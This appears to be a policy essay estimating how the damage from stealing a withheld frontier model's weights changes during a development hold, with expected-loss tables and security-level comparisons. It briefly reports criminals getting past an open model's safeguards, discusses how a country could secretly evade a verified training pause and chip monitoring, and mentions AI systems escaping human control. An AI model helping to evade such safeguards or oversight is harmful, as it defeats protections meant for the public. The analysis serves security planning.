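A few months is still a large addition to a lag of three to ten months. The published lags, including the 93 and 177 days that Raschka measured, all describe models that anyone could query. Suppose a rival needs five months to match the best model on sale, and would need another four to match a withheld model if it could keep distilling at each step. The usual method puts the total at nine months. But nobody sells a model good enough to help with the last four months of progress. If that stretch takes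 one and a half times as long without distillation, G is 5 + 4 × 1.5, or 11 months, and if it takes twice as long, G is 13 months.

Two things limit this effect. First, Interconnects notes that frontier companies use internal models to generate training data for the models they sell. A rival that queries the public model may therefore be learning indirectly from the withheld one. Second, when a single company withholds a model, its rivals soon release equally good models that distillers can use instead. This second limit no longer applies if all the leading American companies slow down together.

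### All American developers slow while China continues

The usual objection to a national slowdown is that China would use it to catch up. Most measurements of China's lag cannot test this, because they come from a period when the US had not slowed down. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how the gap would change if the US did slow down. In their account, Chinese developers would keep their domestic chips, researchers and data, but could gain less from the US through distillation, espionage, the use of American models in research, chip smuggling and purchases of training environments.

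Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a domestic slowdown to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil, and worse American models and algorithms to steal. *America First* makes a similar case about open-weight models, arguing that Kimi K3 clearly borrowed something from American models, though nobody can say exactly how much.

The effect would be delayed. A Chinese company six months behind could keep distilling models that are already public until it had matched them, and the lack of newer ones would slow it only after that. Smuggled chips would also keep working. The slowdown would therefore do little to protect a withheld model that is only slightly better than those on sale, and more to protect one that is far ahead.

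Estimates of how long the US could pause before losing its lead are short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei's range is six to 12 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) hoped that slowing down would allow an extra year or two for alignment work without giving up the American lead.

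These numbers are compatible only if the US slows without stopping, or if China slows as well. If the US has a nine-month lead and drops to half speed while China continues at full speed, China gains half a month every month and catches up after 18 months. If China also slows, to three quarters of its former speed, the lead lasts three years. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead, and concludes that the US probably needs an agreement with China. Amodei considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. One reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other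 ways to hold China back.

In the example with China at full speed, a Chinese developer that stole the best American model in month 1 would erase the US lead almost immediately. The US would then have to end the slowdown or let China pass it, and would lose about 17 months of planned safety work. If the theft came in month 15, the US would lose three months. The damage from theft falls over time in this case, but only because the US is using up the lead that a thief would otherwise take.

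Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, and that the US would be wrong to rely on its lead in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying algorithmic secrets.

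A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that, with equally capable models, the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. The speedup is smaller than the difference in computing power because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The American company could cut its research computing to 29% of its total and still keep pace with its counterpart, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

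Stealing the weights would not give a thief any chips. A thief with a ninth of the computing power could run only about a ninth as many copies, and American companies could speed up again after discovering the theft. The theft would therefore do less damage than one would expect from the months of lead lost. Parrack considers two objections: the advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies did not pool theirs. Having more computing power also doesn't protect against a hacker or terrorist who needs only one copy. Parrack concludes that the US should use a slowdown to secure its companies against espionage, because they are not currently on course to withstand a state.

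### Every major developer stops under a verified agreement

The slowdown could instead be international. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would create a coalition led by the US and China, ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict research into better algorithms, which could otherwise let developers build increasingly capable models under the limit. During the halt, which might last for decades, inspectors would locate AI chips and check what their owners used them for.

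Every route for rivals to catch up would then be closed or much narrower. Nobody could train an equivalent of the best existing models, and few people could lawfully look for methods to do it with less compute. Rivals could still match a model below the limit, but premise 2 fails for any model above it.

Many existing models are above the limit, and the agreement would let people continue to use them. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times the limit, so a rival would need methods 500 times as efficient to match it lawfully. That would take nearly six years at RAND's rate of a threefold improvement each year, or almost three at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. It would take longer if the research restrictions worked.

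A stolen copy would therefore put its holder above the limit that everyone else is held to. The advantage would be as large in the thirtieth month as in the first, because nobody else would have advanced. If everyone knew when the pause would end, a later thief would have less time to use the copy, so the savings in the bottom row of the earlier table shrink, though they never fall below the original six-month lead while the pause lasts. If the pause had no fixed end, a thief in the third year could expect the advantage to last as long as a thief in the first year could.

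Criminals would have no substitute either, since nobody could train and publish an open-weight model as capable as the withheld one. Defenders would also have no newer frontier models to help them against an attacker who had a model that capable.

The proposed checks on chips would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. The coalition would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, perhaps enough for one compressed copy of a very large model. A thief who stayed within the rule could use the model for planning or writing attack software, but could not run the thousands of copies that would transform a national research programme.

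If the agreement covered only the US and China, the next closest country would remain free to build. Scher and colleagues expect it to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Stealing a withheld model in month 1 of the pause would save that country about 23 months, far more than it would save a Chinese company today.

### The same agreement with a hidden cheat

A country that secretly breaks the agreement can train its own model or steal one. The agreement makes training hard. At about half its peak speed, an H100 performs roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations in a year, so 16 of them would need four years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. The speculative estimate for Claude Mythos is 10²⁷ training operations. To perform that many in one year, a country would have to hide more than 60,000 H100s. These would cost about $2 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give, and their electricity use could reveal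 them. Stealing a model would avoid the training run, so good verification makes theft more attractive relative to training.

Suppose a cheat starts six months behind the held model and works in secret at a tenth of its normal pace. After a three-year pause, it has made 3.6 months of progress and is still 2.4 months behind. Now suppose it steals the model in month 12, and the copy makes its research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example. It then works at half its normal pace for the remaining two years and ends the pause 12 months ahead of the held model, which is 14.4 months further than it would have got without the theft. If it stole the model in month 30 instead, it would gain 5.4 months.

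The fivefold figure is probably too high for a cheat with few chips, because its experiments would have to wait for them. But even a small gain would matter more than it would in an ordinary race, where competitors might overtake the thief within months. Under the agreement, the honest parties would not be advancing their own models and might not know that they needed to.

The held model's developer would also lose its best way of judging how much a theft would matter, which is to test the models its rivals release. A rival that cheats on the pause releases nothing. Unless intelligence agencies or whistleblowers discover its project, the developer can't tell whether the rival has already matched the held model or is still years away, and so has no evidence to justify treating the weights as less valuable.

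Chip inspections might not reveal what the cheat did with a stolen copy either. Epoch AI notes that about four billion tokens of a strong model's answers can be enough to distil it. Training an existing model of 32 billion weights on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. That is less than a tenth of the level at which the agreement would start to monitor training.

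## Why an old stolen model can stay dangerous after rivals match it

An old model can still do harm. One that can break into hospital networks stays dangerous for as long as hospitals have the weaknesses it exploits. This is a common objection to premise 3, that a stolen copy makes little difference once other developers have reached the held model's level. It does not refute the premise, because stealing the model adds danger only if the thief could not otherwise have had that ability, or would have had to wait for it.

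For example, someone who stole the open-weight model GLM-5.3 from Zhipu's servers today could do serious harm with it, but the theft would have added none of that harm because anyone can already download the model. AISI points out that a developer cannot undo an open-weight release.

Stealing a year-old withheld model could still give someone an ability they cannot get elsewhere if the newest products all refuse dangerous requests, even though the old model may look unimpressive beside them.

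### The two matching dates

Two dates affect how much damage a theft does. The private match is when the leading rival has an equally capable model for its own use. The open match is when anyone can download one. Between these dates, a stolen copy is worth little to the leading rival but may be worth a lot to everyone else. After the open match, a stolen copy adds little to misuse.

A rival's private model of equal ability does not help other thieves if its safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, and more determined attackers might do better. Even so, a criminal group could not count on getting the same help from Claude as from a stolen model of equal ability.

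The time between a rival first matching a withheld model and an open-weight model matching it depends mostly on whether the leading rival publishes its weights. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks for safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. If one of these developers is the first to match a withheld model, the weights of the matching model may be public within weeks.

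If the first developer to match the withheld model keeps its own weights secret, an open-weight equivalent can take much longer to appear. OpenAI came close to Claude Mythos Preview within weeks, but an open-weight equivalent probably took until November. A government could also order its companies to stop publishing weights. An open-weight equivalent might then never appear, even if several companies had matched the withheld model.

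### A lead that survives in one field

Claims that one model has matched another usually refer to average scores, and the stolen model may still be ahead in the skill the thief wants. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, GLM-5.2 matched one closed model in general ability and a different one in hacking, and those two models had come out two months apart.

Skills within hacking can differ more than that. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Zhipu figures reported by eWeek. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A thief who wanted to carry out attacks would therefore still have gained from stealing Mythos 5 in August, even though the theft would have added nothing by then judging by CyberGym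 alone.

But leads in a single field also end. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks only about three months after GLM-5.3's launch. The size of such a lead also depends on the test and the models compared. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and the older Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

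Open models may therefore match a withheld model's dangerous abilities at different times. The developer cannot rule out that a theft would increase misuse until open models have matched all of them.

### Later training, better tools and longer reasoning

Someone who steals a withheld model can make it more capable by training it further, giving it better tools or letting it work longer on each problem.

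An early attempt to measure such gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main stage of training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, or having it write many solutions and choosing the best. To compare the techniques, they used a measure called the compute-equivalent gain:

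compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the original model. C′ is the compute needed to train a model that scores as well without the technique as the original does with it. A gain of 5 means the technique improves the score as much as using five times the training compute would.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Training a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and about 20 times the training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates.

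Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were narrow; one technique was worth a factor of more than 3,900 in following instructions but did not help on many other language tests. Developers now build several of these techniques into their models before release, so a thief could not expect to get the full gain by applying them to a model from 2026.

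More recent evidence comes from Zhipu's model description, *GLM-5.3*. It says the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that all of the improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the main stage. The model's score on Zhipu's own coding benchmark rose by 50%, and its scores on tests of its ability to build attacks more than doubled. Zhipu wrote that hacking ability had developed faster than it expected.

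Outside assessments support this. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* judged from the published benchmarks that the extra training had brought the model roughly to the frontier in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks by itself. The model reached that level with about 750 billion weights, a third as many as Kimi K3.

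If GLM-5.2 had been a secret model that someone stole in June, the thief might therefore have had a much more dangerous model by August. But only a capable AI developer could have done that training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the training required more practice tasks than Zhipu's staff could build, so the company used AI agents to build them and a separate grader to check that each was solvable. A leading state could do the same, but most criminal groups could not.

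A stolen model could become more dangerous as better tools for using it are passed around. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's sudden success in finding flaws with AI both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them, running them at scale and filtering their results. Mozilla does not separate the two effects. Still, a thief could use techniques like these with an old model, including techniques that nobody had thought of when the developer last tested it.

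Longer reasoning also helps, at a price. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in the compute used to run a model counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. Running a stolen model with 100 times the usual compute per task, which is two tenfold increases, would then be worth

10^(0.7 × 2) = 10^1.4 ≈ 25 times the training compute.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, so this equals about two years of growth. The thief would pay 100 times as much for each task, which might be acceptable for one valuable target but not for a service with thousands of customers. Ord also warns that many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, and that longer reasoning helps some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, much more than others.

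After the open match, these improvements no longer make a theft much worse, because anyone can also apply them to the open-weight model. Before then, they can delay the matching dates. Suppose a rival reaches the held model's level in month 8, partly through better post-training. If a thief could use the same methods to improve the stolen copy by three months' worth of progress, the rival would not match that copy until month 11. A developer that compared new models with its unimproved held model would conclude three months too early that a theft no longer mattered.

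### Who can afford to run the copy

As hardware gets cheaper, more people can run the same weights. The essay *How powerful AIs get cheap* compares AI to cryptography. Researchers published the RSA encryption method in the late 1970s, but consumers lacked the computing power to use it until the early 1990s. Similarly, a small company or a gang might later be able to afford to run a stolen model that only a government can afford to run today.

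This matters most for large-scale use, because small-scale use is already affordable. A model of GLM-5.3's size needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight, which takes ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. In AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks, one long attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A group that could not afford to run thousands of copies might still afford a few attacks.

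Better chips cut the cost of running the old weights by only about a third a year, so a tenfold fall takes nearly six years. New models get cheaper much faster. Epoch AI found that models running on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, and these were new, smaller models. Anyone who can download one has little reason to run a large stolen model. Falling running costs therefore make a theft more damaging mainly when no open-weight equivalent exists, as in a pause that covers every major developer.

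### Gains that build up from the day of the theft

In the earlier example of faster AI research, a rival that stole the model in month 1 gained 24 months' worth of extra progress. It would keep that gain after month 7, when its own work would have produced an equally good model.

That advantage would probably shrink as others learned from the thief's work. If it shrank by 45% a year, within the range Zhang and colleagues measured for developers' capability leads, the 24 months would become 13 after one year and seven after two. This is only a rough guide, because it applies a rate measured on leads between companies to a much larger advantage. But it shows how the effects of a single early theft could outlast the held model's own lead by years.

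However, this lasting damage comes from thefts early in the hold, before the rival has an equally good model of its own. The research gains are a strong reason to protect a model well from the first day, but they are not evidence that a late theft would do much damage.

Weights can also contain trade secrets or reveal weaknesses that the developer's newer models share, and a late thief could benefit from either.

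### What defenders do with the time

Potential victims can use a hold to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Toner argues that a fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, so trying to keep it from everyone indefinitely would require ever more intrusive controls and still fail. Toner wants governments and companies to use the buffer to make attacks less harmful instead. For hacking, this could mean training critical infrastructure operators, building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from large attacks.

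A theft cuts this preparation short by giving someone the ability before the open match. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) names theft as one reason why society should not rely only on controlling access to models. The paper distinguishes three ways to reduce the harm from an ability that is already available. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to get into a company's systems. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), or keep false documents on its servers so stolen information is less useful (remedy).

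A simple calculation shows how much preparation could reduce theft damage. Suppose the open match comes in month 12 and defenders halve the number of systems a stolen model could attack every six months. In month s of the hold, the share still vulnerable is 2^(−s/6). Adding up this share from the theft in month t until the open match gives

damage = ∫ from t to 12 of 2^(−s/6) ds = (6 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(−t/6) − 2^(−2)).

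The damage, measured in months of attacks on an unprepared world, is 6.5 for a theft on the first day and 2.2 for a theft in month 6, halfway to when an open model matches the stolen one. The later theft therefore does about a third as much damage as the earlier one, but it would have done half as much if defenders had done nothing.

Preparation also helps when nobody catches up. If no open model ever matches the stolen one, the formula gives 8.7 for a theft on the first day and 2.2 for a theft after a year, a fall of three quarters. The damage from misuse could therefore still fall during a verified pause that stops every rival, provided that defenders know what the withheld model can do and can protect against it. The pause would not reduce a rival state's gain in the race. Toner's argument about buffers likewise excludes competition between states and the risk of AI systems escaping human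 control.

The assumption that vulnerability halves every six months is invented, and the real rate varies greatly between organisations. Mozilla is among the most encouraging cases. In April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, announced that a single release of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. He wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

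Few organisations can move that fast. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) points out that most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. Security teams often have to test that a patch will not crash anything before they install it, and many fixes require them to take systems offline. Defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, but because of these delays, that number is a poor measure of how many computers remain vulnerable.

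Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. Attackers already act quickly. Digital Today describes one flaw in an AI development tool that attackers exploited 20 hours after its disclosure.

By October, an open-weight model could do some of the same work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, working from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks succeeded against all six releases tested, for about $1,000 of computing each, though preparing the experiments brought the total spent on Firefox to over $100,000. Similar attempts against Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about another $100,000.

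Someone who wanted to attack Firefox this way in October did not need to steal Mythos Preview, because a free model was good enough. But a better stolen model might have succeeded against Chrome, where GLM-5.3 failed. Ament and colleagues do not consider that failure strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The experiments also show that Mozilla, despite having used Mythos Preview months earlier, still had gaps that an open-weight model could exploit.

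It is harder to tell how often criminals have used such models successfully. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, as Blanco reported. That was too soon to show that the model was harmless. Attackers who run a model on their own machines also leave no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model they used.

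For biological threats, a buffer of several months may be far too short. The preparations Toner suggests include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing a universal flu vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment. Software companies can deliver a fix in days, but a new vaccine can take years. A developer that withholds a model because it could help someone create a pathogen should therefore expect a year of preparation to provide much less protection than it would against hacking. Toner also warns that a new technique might suddenly make widely available models much better at hacking, which could end a buffer before defenders were ready.

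### Three thieves one year into a hold

An invented case shows how these effects combine. The leading rival state privately matches the held model in month 8, and an open-weight equivalent appears in month 15. The rival state needs one month to put a stolen copy to use, because it already has similar models. A smaller state and a criminal group, neither of which can train a frontier model, each need two. The thief's head start is

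head start = matching date − month of theft − months to put the copy to use,

or zero if the result is negative. The rival's matching date is the private match, and the others' is the open match. The last column supposes that open-weight developers stop publishing strong models, so that the open match is delayed until month 36.

| Thief | Theft in month 1 | Theft in month 12 | Theft in month 12, open match delayed |
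|---|---|---|---|
| Leading rival state | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller state | 12 months | 1 month | 22 months |
| Criminal group | 12 months | 1 month | 22 months |

The leading rival state gains far more from an early theft than the six-month head start suggests, because the copy also speeds up its research during that time. It gains almost nothing from a theft after a year. Even if it could improve the copy by three months' worth of progress, its own models would have matched the improved version in month 11. If the held model stayed ahead in one military skill until month 14, the rival would have a one-month advantage in that skill. It might also learn something from secrets in the weights.

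The smaller state has more to gain from a late theft. Its engineers can remove the model's safeguards, adapt it to the local language and use it for surveillance or espionage. It could also train smaller models on the copy's answers and keep them after an openly published model matches the original. But it could not have built such a model itself, so how long the theft gives it an advantage depends on when foreign developers publish an equivalent. That advantage lasts a month if they publish in month 15, and nearly two years if they stop publishing.

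The criminal group has the same head start but can do less with it. It cannot afford extensive retraining and must find at least ten or so suitable chips. It can already use weaker open-weight models, so the theft adds only the attacks it could not have carried out with them. By June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's restrictions, according to a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

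The harm the group could do also depends on defenders. If they keep halving the number of vulnerable systems every six months, a theft in month 1 with the normal open match does as much damage as 4.6 months of attacks on an unprepared world. A theft in month 12 does only 0.2 months' worth. With the delayed open match, the month-12 theft does only 1.6 months' worth, because most of its 22 months come after defenders have fixed the easier problems.

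If defenders instead stop improving after the first year, with a quarter of systems still vulnerable, a theft in month 12 causes damage of 5.5 when the open-weight match is delayed. A theft in month 1 with the match at the normal time causes 4.7, so a late theft could do more damage than an early one if both the spread of open-weight models and the work of defenders had stalled.

The rows of the table are also not fully separate, because thieves can pass on what they steal. A leading state that no longer needs the copy could give it to an ally, or hackers could steal it from that state. The damage would then depend on how long the new holder would otherwise have waited for a comparable model.

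## What security a long hold needs as the damage changes

Premise 4 of the argument for easing security is that a developer should match its security to the damage a theft would do. A developer does not know whether or when a theft will happen, so it has to multiply the damage at each date by the chance of a theft at that date, and add up the results over the whole hold.

### Expected loss over three years and over ten

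Let p be the yearly chance of a theft, D(t) the damage a theft would do t years into the hold, and T the length of the hold in years. Then

expected loss = ∫ from 0 to T of p × D(t) dt.

Suppose that p is 1% throughout and that a theft on the first day would do 100 units of damage. If the damage never falls, as in a verified pause that stops every developer, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or 1 unit a year. If the damage halves every six months, D(t) is 100 × 2^(−2t) and

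expected loss = (1 ÷ (2 ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−2T)),

which never exceeds 0.72 units, however long the hold. In an intermediate case, 30 units are lasting damage, which a theft would do however late it came, and the other 70 halve every six months.

| How the damage changes | Expected loss over 3 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never falls | 3.0 | 10 |
| 30% lasts, the rest halves every six months | 1.4 | 3.5 |
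| All of it halves every six months | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The ten-year figures are slightly too high, because a 1% chance of theft each year gives a 9.6% chance of at least one theft in ten years, not 10%.

If all the damage fades, three quarters of the expected loss comes in the first year, and extending the hold from three years to ten adds almost nothing to it. In the intermediate case, lasting damage adds 0.3 units to the expected loss every year, which makes up 64% of the total over three years and 86% over ten.

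A developer planning a long hold should put more effort into estimating the lasting part of the damage than the speed of catch-up. Doubling the time the fading part takes to halve, from six months to 12, would raise the ten-year loss from 3.5 to 4.0, while doubling the lasting part from 30% to 60% would raise it from 3.5 to 6.3.

The lasting part of the damage is whatever a thief would still gain by stealing the model late in the pause, such as an ability that no open-weight model offers or a secret in the weights that nobody else has found. Lasting gains from research done with an early copy count towards the initial damage of 100 instead.

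### How much more risk a developer could accept

A developer that accepted an expected loss of 1 unit a year at the start might accept the same later. The yearly chance of theft it could tolerate would then be

tolerable chance = 1% × 100 ÷ D(t).

| Time into the hold | All damage halves every six months | 30% of the damage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 4% | 2.1% |
| 2 years | 16% | 2.9% |
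| 3 years | 64% | 3.2% |

If none of the damage is lasting, the developer could almost stop guarding the model after three years. If 30% is lasting, D(t) never falls below 30, so the tolerable chance of theft can rise to at most about 3.3 times its starting value (100 ÷ 30).

It is hard to say whether this would justify dropping a security level, because RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system should stop and gives no probabilities. RAND's sample systems allow a rough comparison, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has the same chance q of getting through each layer. Going from eight layers to four then raises the chance of getting through them all from q⁸ to q⁴, a factor of 1 ÷ q⁴. If q is 50%, the factor is 16. It stays below 3.3, the increase that 30% lasting damage allows, only if q is above 74%, meaning that each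 layer usually fails. One weakness can open several layers at once, so the real factor may be smaller, but dropping a full level probably still raises the risk by a factor of more than 3.3.

But this comparison treats all thieves alike. A drop from SL5 to SL4 mainly helps the most capable states, which may gain the least from a late copy. Suppose the drop raises such a state's yearly chance of success from 1% to 10%. If the state has privately matched the model and a theft would now do 5 units of damage, the expected loss is 0.5 units a year, half what it was on the first day. If a theft would still do 30 units, the expected loss is 3 units a year. A drop from SL3 to SL2 would instead let in criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and criminals can gain a lot from a copy until an open-weight model matches it.

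A developer could therefore have good reason to give up SL5 after the private match but keep SL3 until the open match. The risk is that a state that steals the model passes its copy on. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that leading states would not want terrorists to have a very powerful model either, and might share it only with allies. If so, security that stops weaker attackers is worth having even if a leading state can break in.

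Keeping the chance of theft at 1% also gets harder over time. RAND rated how likely a single operation is to succeed, and noted that many attempts raise the total chance. It said the top cyber powers can run standard operations more than 100 times a year. If attackers made 100 attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one theft would be 9.5% over one year and 26% over three.

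A long hold also weakens defences that work by slowing the thief down. One of RAND's SL4 measures is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the system holding the weights, though the experts it consulted disagreed about how useful such limits are. If a thief could smuggle out 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, stealing a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. That limit would protect the model for a six-month hold but not for a one-year hold. New attack methods also appear, and old ones become easier to use, so a developer's security may become less effective if it stays unchanged.

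### Why security has to come before the model

A theft usually does the most damage at the start of a hold, but the strongest security takes years to build. Suppose a developer finishes its security two years after its model. If the damage a theft would do halves every six months, 94% of the expected loss comes before the security is ready. If 30% of the initial damage never fades, the share over a ten-year hold is 31%. Both figures assume a constant chance of theft. They are too low, because theft is easier while the security is unfinished.

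The developer needs this security even before the hold begins, because a thief could take a nearly finished model from the training system. RAND counts training as one of five settings in which weights need protection.

Some of the delay is technical. In 2024, RAND called for developing specialised hardware that would let a company run a model for customers while protecting its weights at SL5. *Implications of the AI security gap* adds that researchers at AI companies depend on a lot of outside software, much of it maintained by independent developers. A company could write its own replacements, but far fewer people would use them, so flaws would be more likely to go unnoticed. Staff would also have to change habits such as gossiping about confidential work. The post estimated that companies were at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5, and that they would probably build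 models that need it before then.

AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, made a similar point about written plans. A company may promise a certain level of security for models with a certain capability, then reach that capability before it has built the security. The site also expected companies to abandon expensive plans, which their safety policies explicitly allow them to do.

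Proposals for solving the timing problem differ mainly in whether AI development should wait. RAND advised companies that need several security levels within a few years to start the slowest measures for the higher levels while still completing the lower ones. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* accepts that a theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, but argues for better security because companies must protect the far more powerful systems they intend to build later.

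Harjas (2026) goes further in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, arguing that the US should not let its companies advance the frontier until they are secure against attacks by states. To show how far they are from that, Harjas cites a July break-in at OpenAI, in which the security startup Hacktron took control of two employees' accounts. Parrack proposes that companies use a slowdown to build the missing protection.

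Amodei has suggested a legal version of this rule. One of his two proposals would block companies from training or deploying new models until they had developed matching safeguards, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He prefers it to a limit on computing power for research because it would reward companies for making their technology safer. He also said Anthropic could extend its own six-week delay if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

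So far, companies have tended to strengthen security after they see what a model can do. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger protection for the company's research environments, partly because of preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A company can tighten access rules or add monitoring in a few weeks, but it cannot build an isolated facility that quickly.

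### Cover time and dated secrecy

Cryptographers have a similar problem when they decide how strongly to encrypt a message. They call the time the message must stay secret its cover time. Anderson (1997), in *Cover time*, applied the idea to medical records. A record showing that a senior government minister had venereal disease as a teenager could do harm decades later, so it might need protection for about 70 years.

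Anderson assumed that computing power doubles every 18 months. Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, so it adds 18 months of protection. Protecting a record for 70 years therefore takes about 47 extra bits. If the strongest attackers can already break 64-bit keys, the record needs a key of about 111 bits. Anderson recommended between 112 and 128.

Whoever encrypts the record must choose a long enough key at the start, because an eavesdropper can save the encrypted text and wait for faster computers. A thief who copies an encrypted model can do the same. A developer could relax its guards and access rules during a hold, but its encryption from the first day has to last for the whole cover time.

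Schneier (1996) gives a rule similar to premise 4 in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*. He writes that most data loses value over time, and that its value should always stay below the cost of breaking its protection. The rule is harder to apply to a withheld model than to medical records. Medical records need protection for about a human lifespan, which is reasonably predictable, but nobody knows in advance when others will match a withheld model.

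American secrecy rules deal with this uncertainty by letting secrecy end either on a set date or when a specified event happens. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, required officials who classify information to choose the date or event based on how long the information would stay sensitive. If they could not identify one within ten years, the information was to stay secret for ten years, or up to 25 if necessary.

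Nuclear weapons data is an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, weapon design information has no automatic release date and stays secret until the government decides to release it. Several countries have developed their own weapons, but no complete design is public, so a detailed one could still help a terrorist group or one of the many countries without nuclear weapons.

A withheld model with dangerous abilities resembles the nuclear exception until an open-weight model matches those abilities. After that, it is more like ordinary classified information. A developer should therefore reduce security only when there is evidence of such a match, because a date fixed at the start would be a guess about how fast others will progress.

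### Tests for stepping security down

A developer has good reasons to want lower security when it is safe. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, researchers under strict security wait for permission to run experiments, cannot freely export their results, and can discuss ideas with fewer colleagues. Safety research may suffer more than other work because much of it requires wide access to the most capable models.

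Strict security could increase the expected loss by making a hold longer. If it kept the yearly chance of theft at 1% but slowed safety work so much that a two-year hold took four years, the expected loss would be 1.7 units with 30% lasting damage. A two-year hold with looser security would have a lower expected loss as long as the yearly chance of theft stayed below about 1.6%.

Before reducing security, the developer should check that an open-weight model has matched the withheld one in every dangerous ability, on private tests as well as public ones. Public tests alone could make the open-weight model seem to have caught up months before it has. Before testing, the developer should improve the withheld model with the latest training methods and tools, as a capable thief would, and give the open-weight model the same help. It should also run enough attempts on each test to tell a real match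 from luck.

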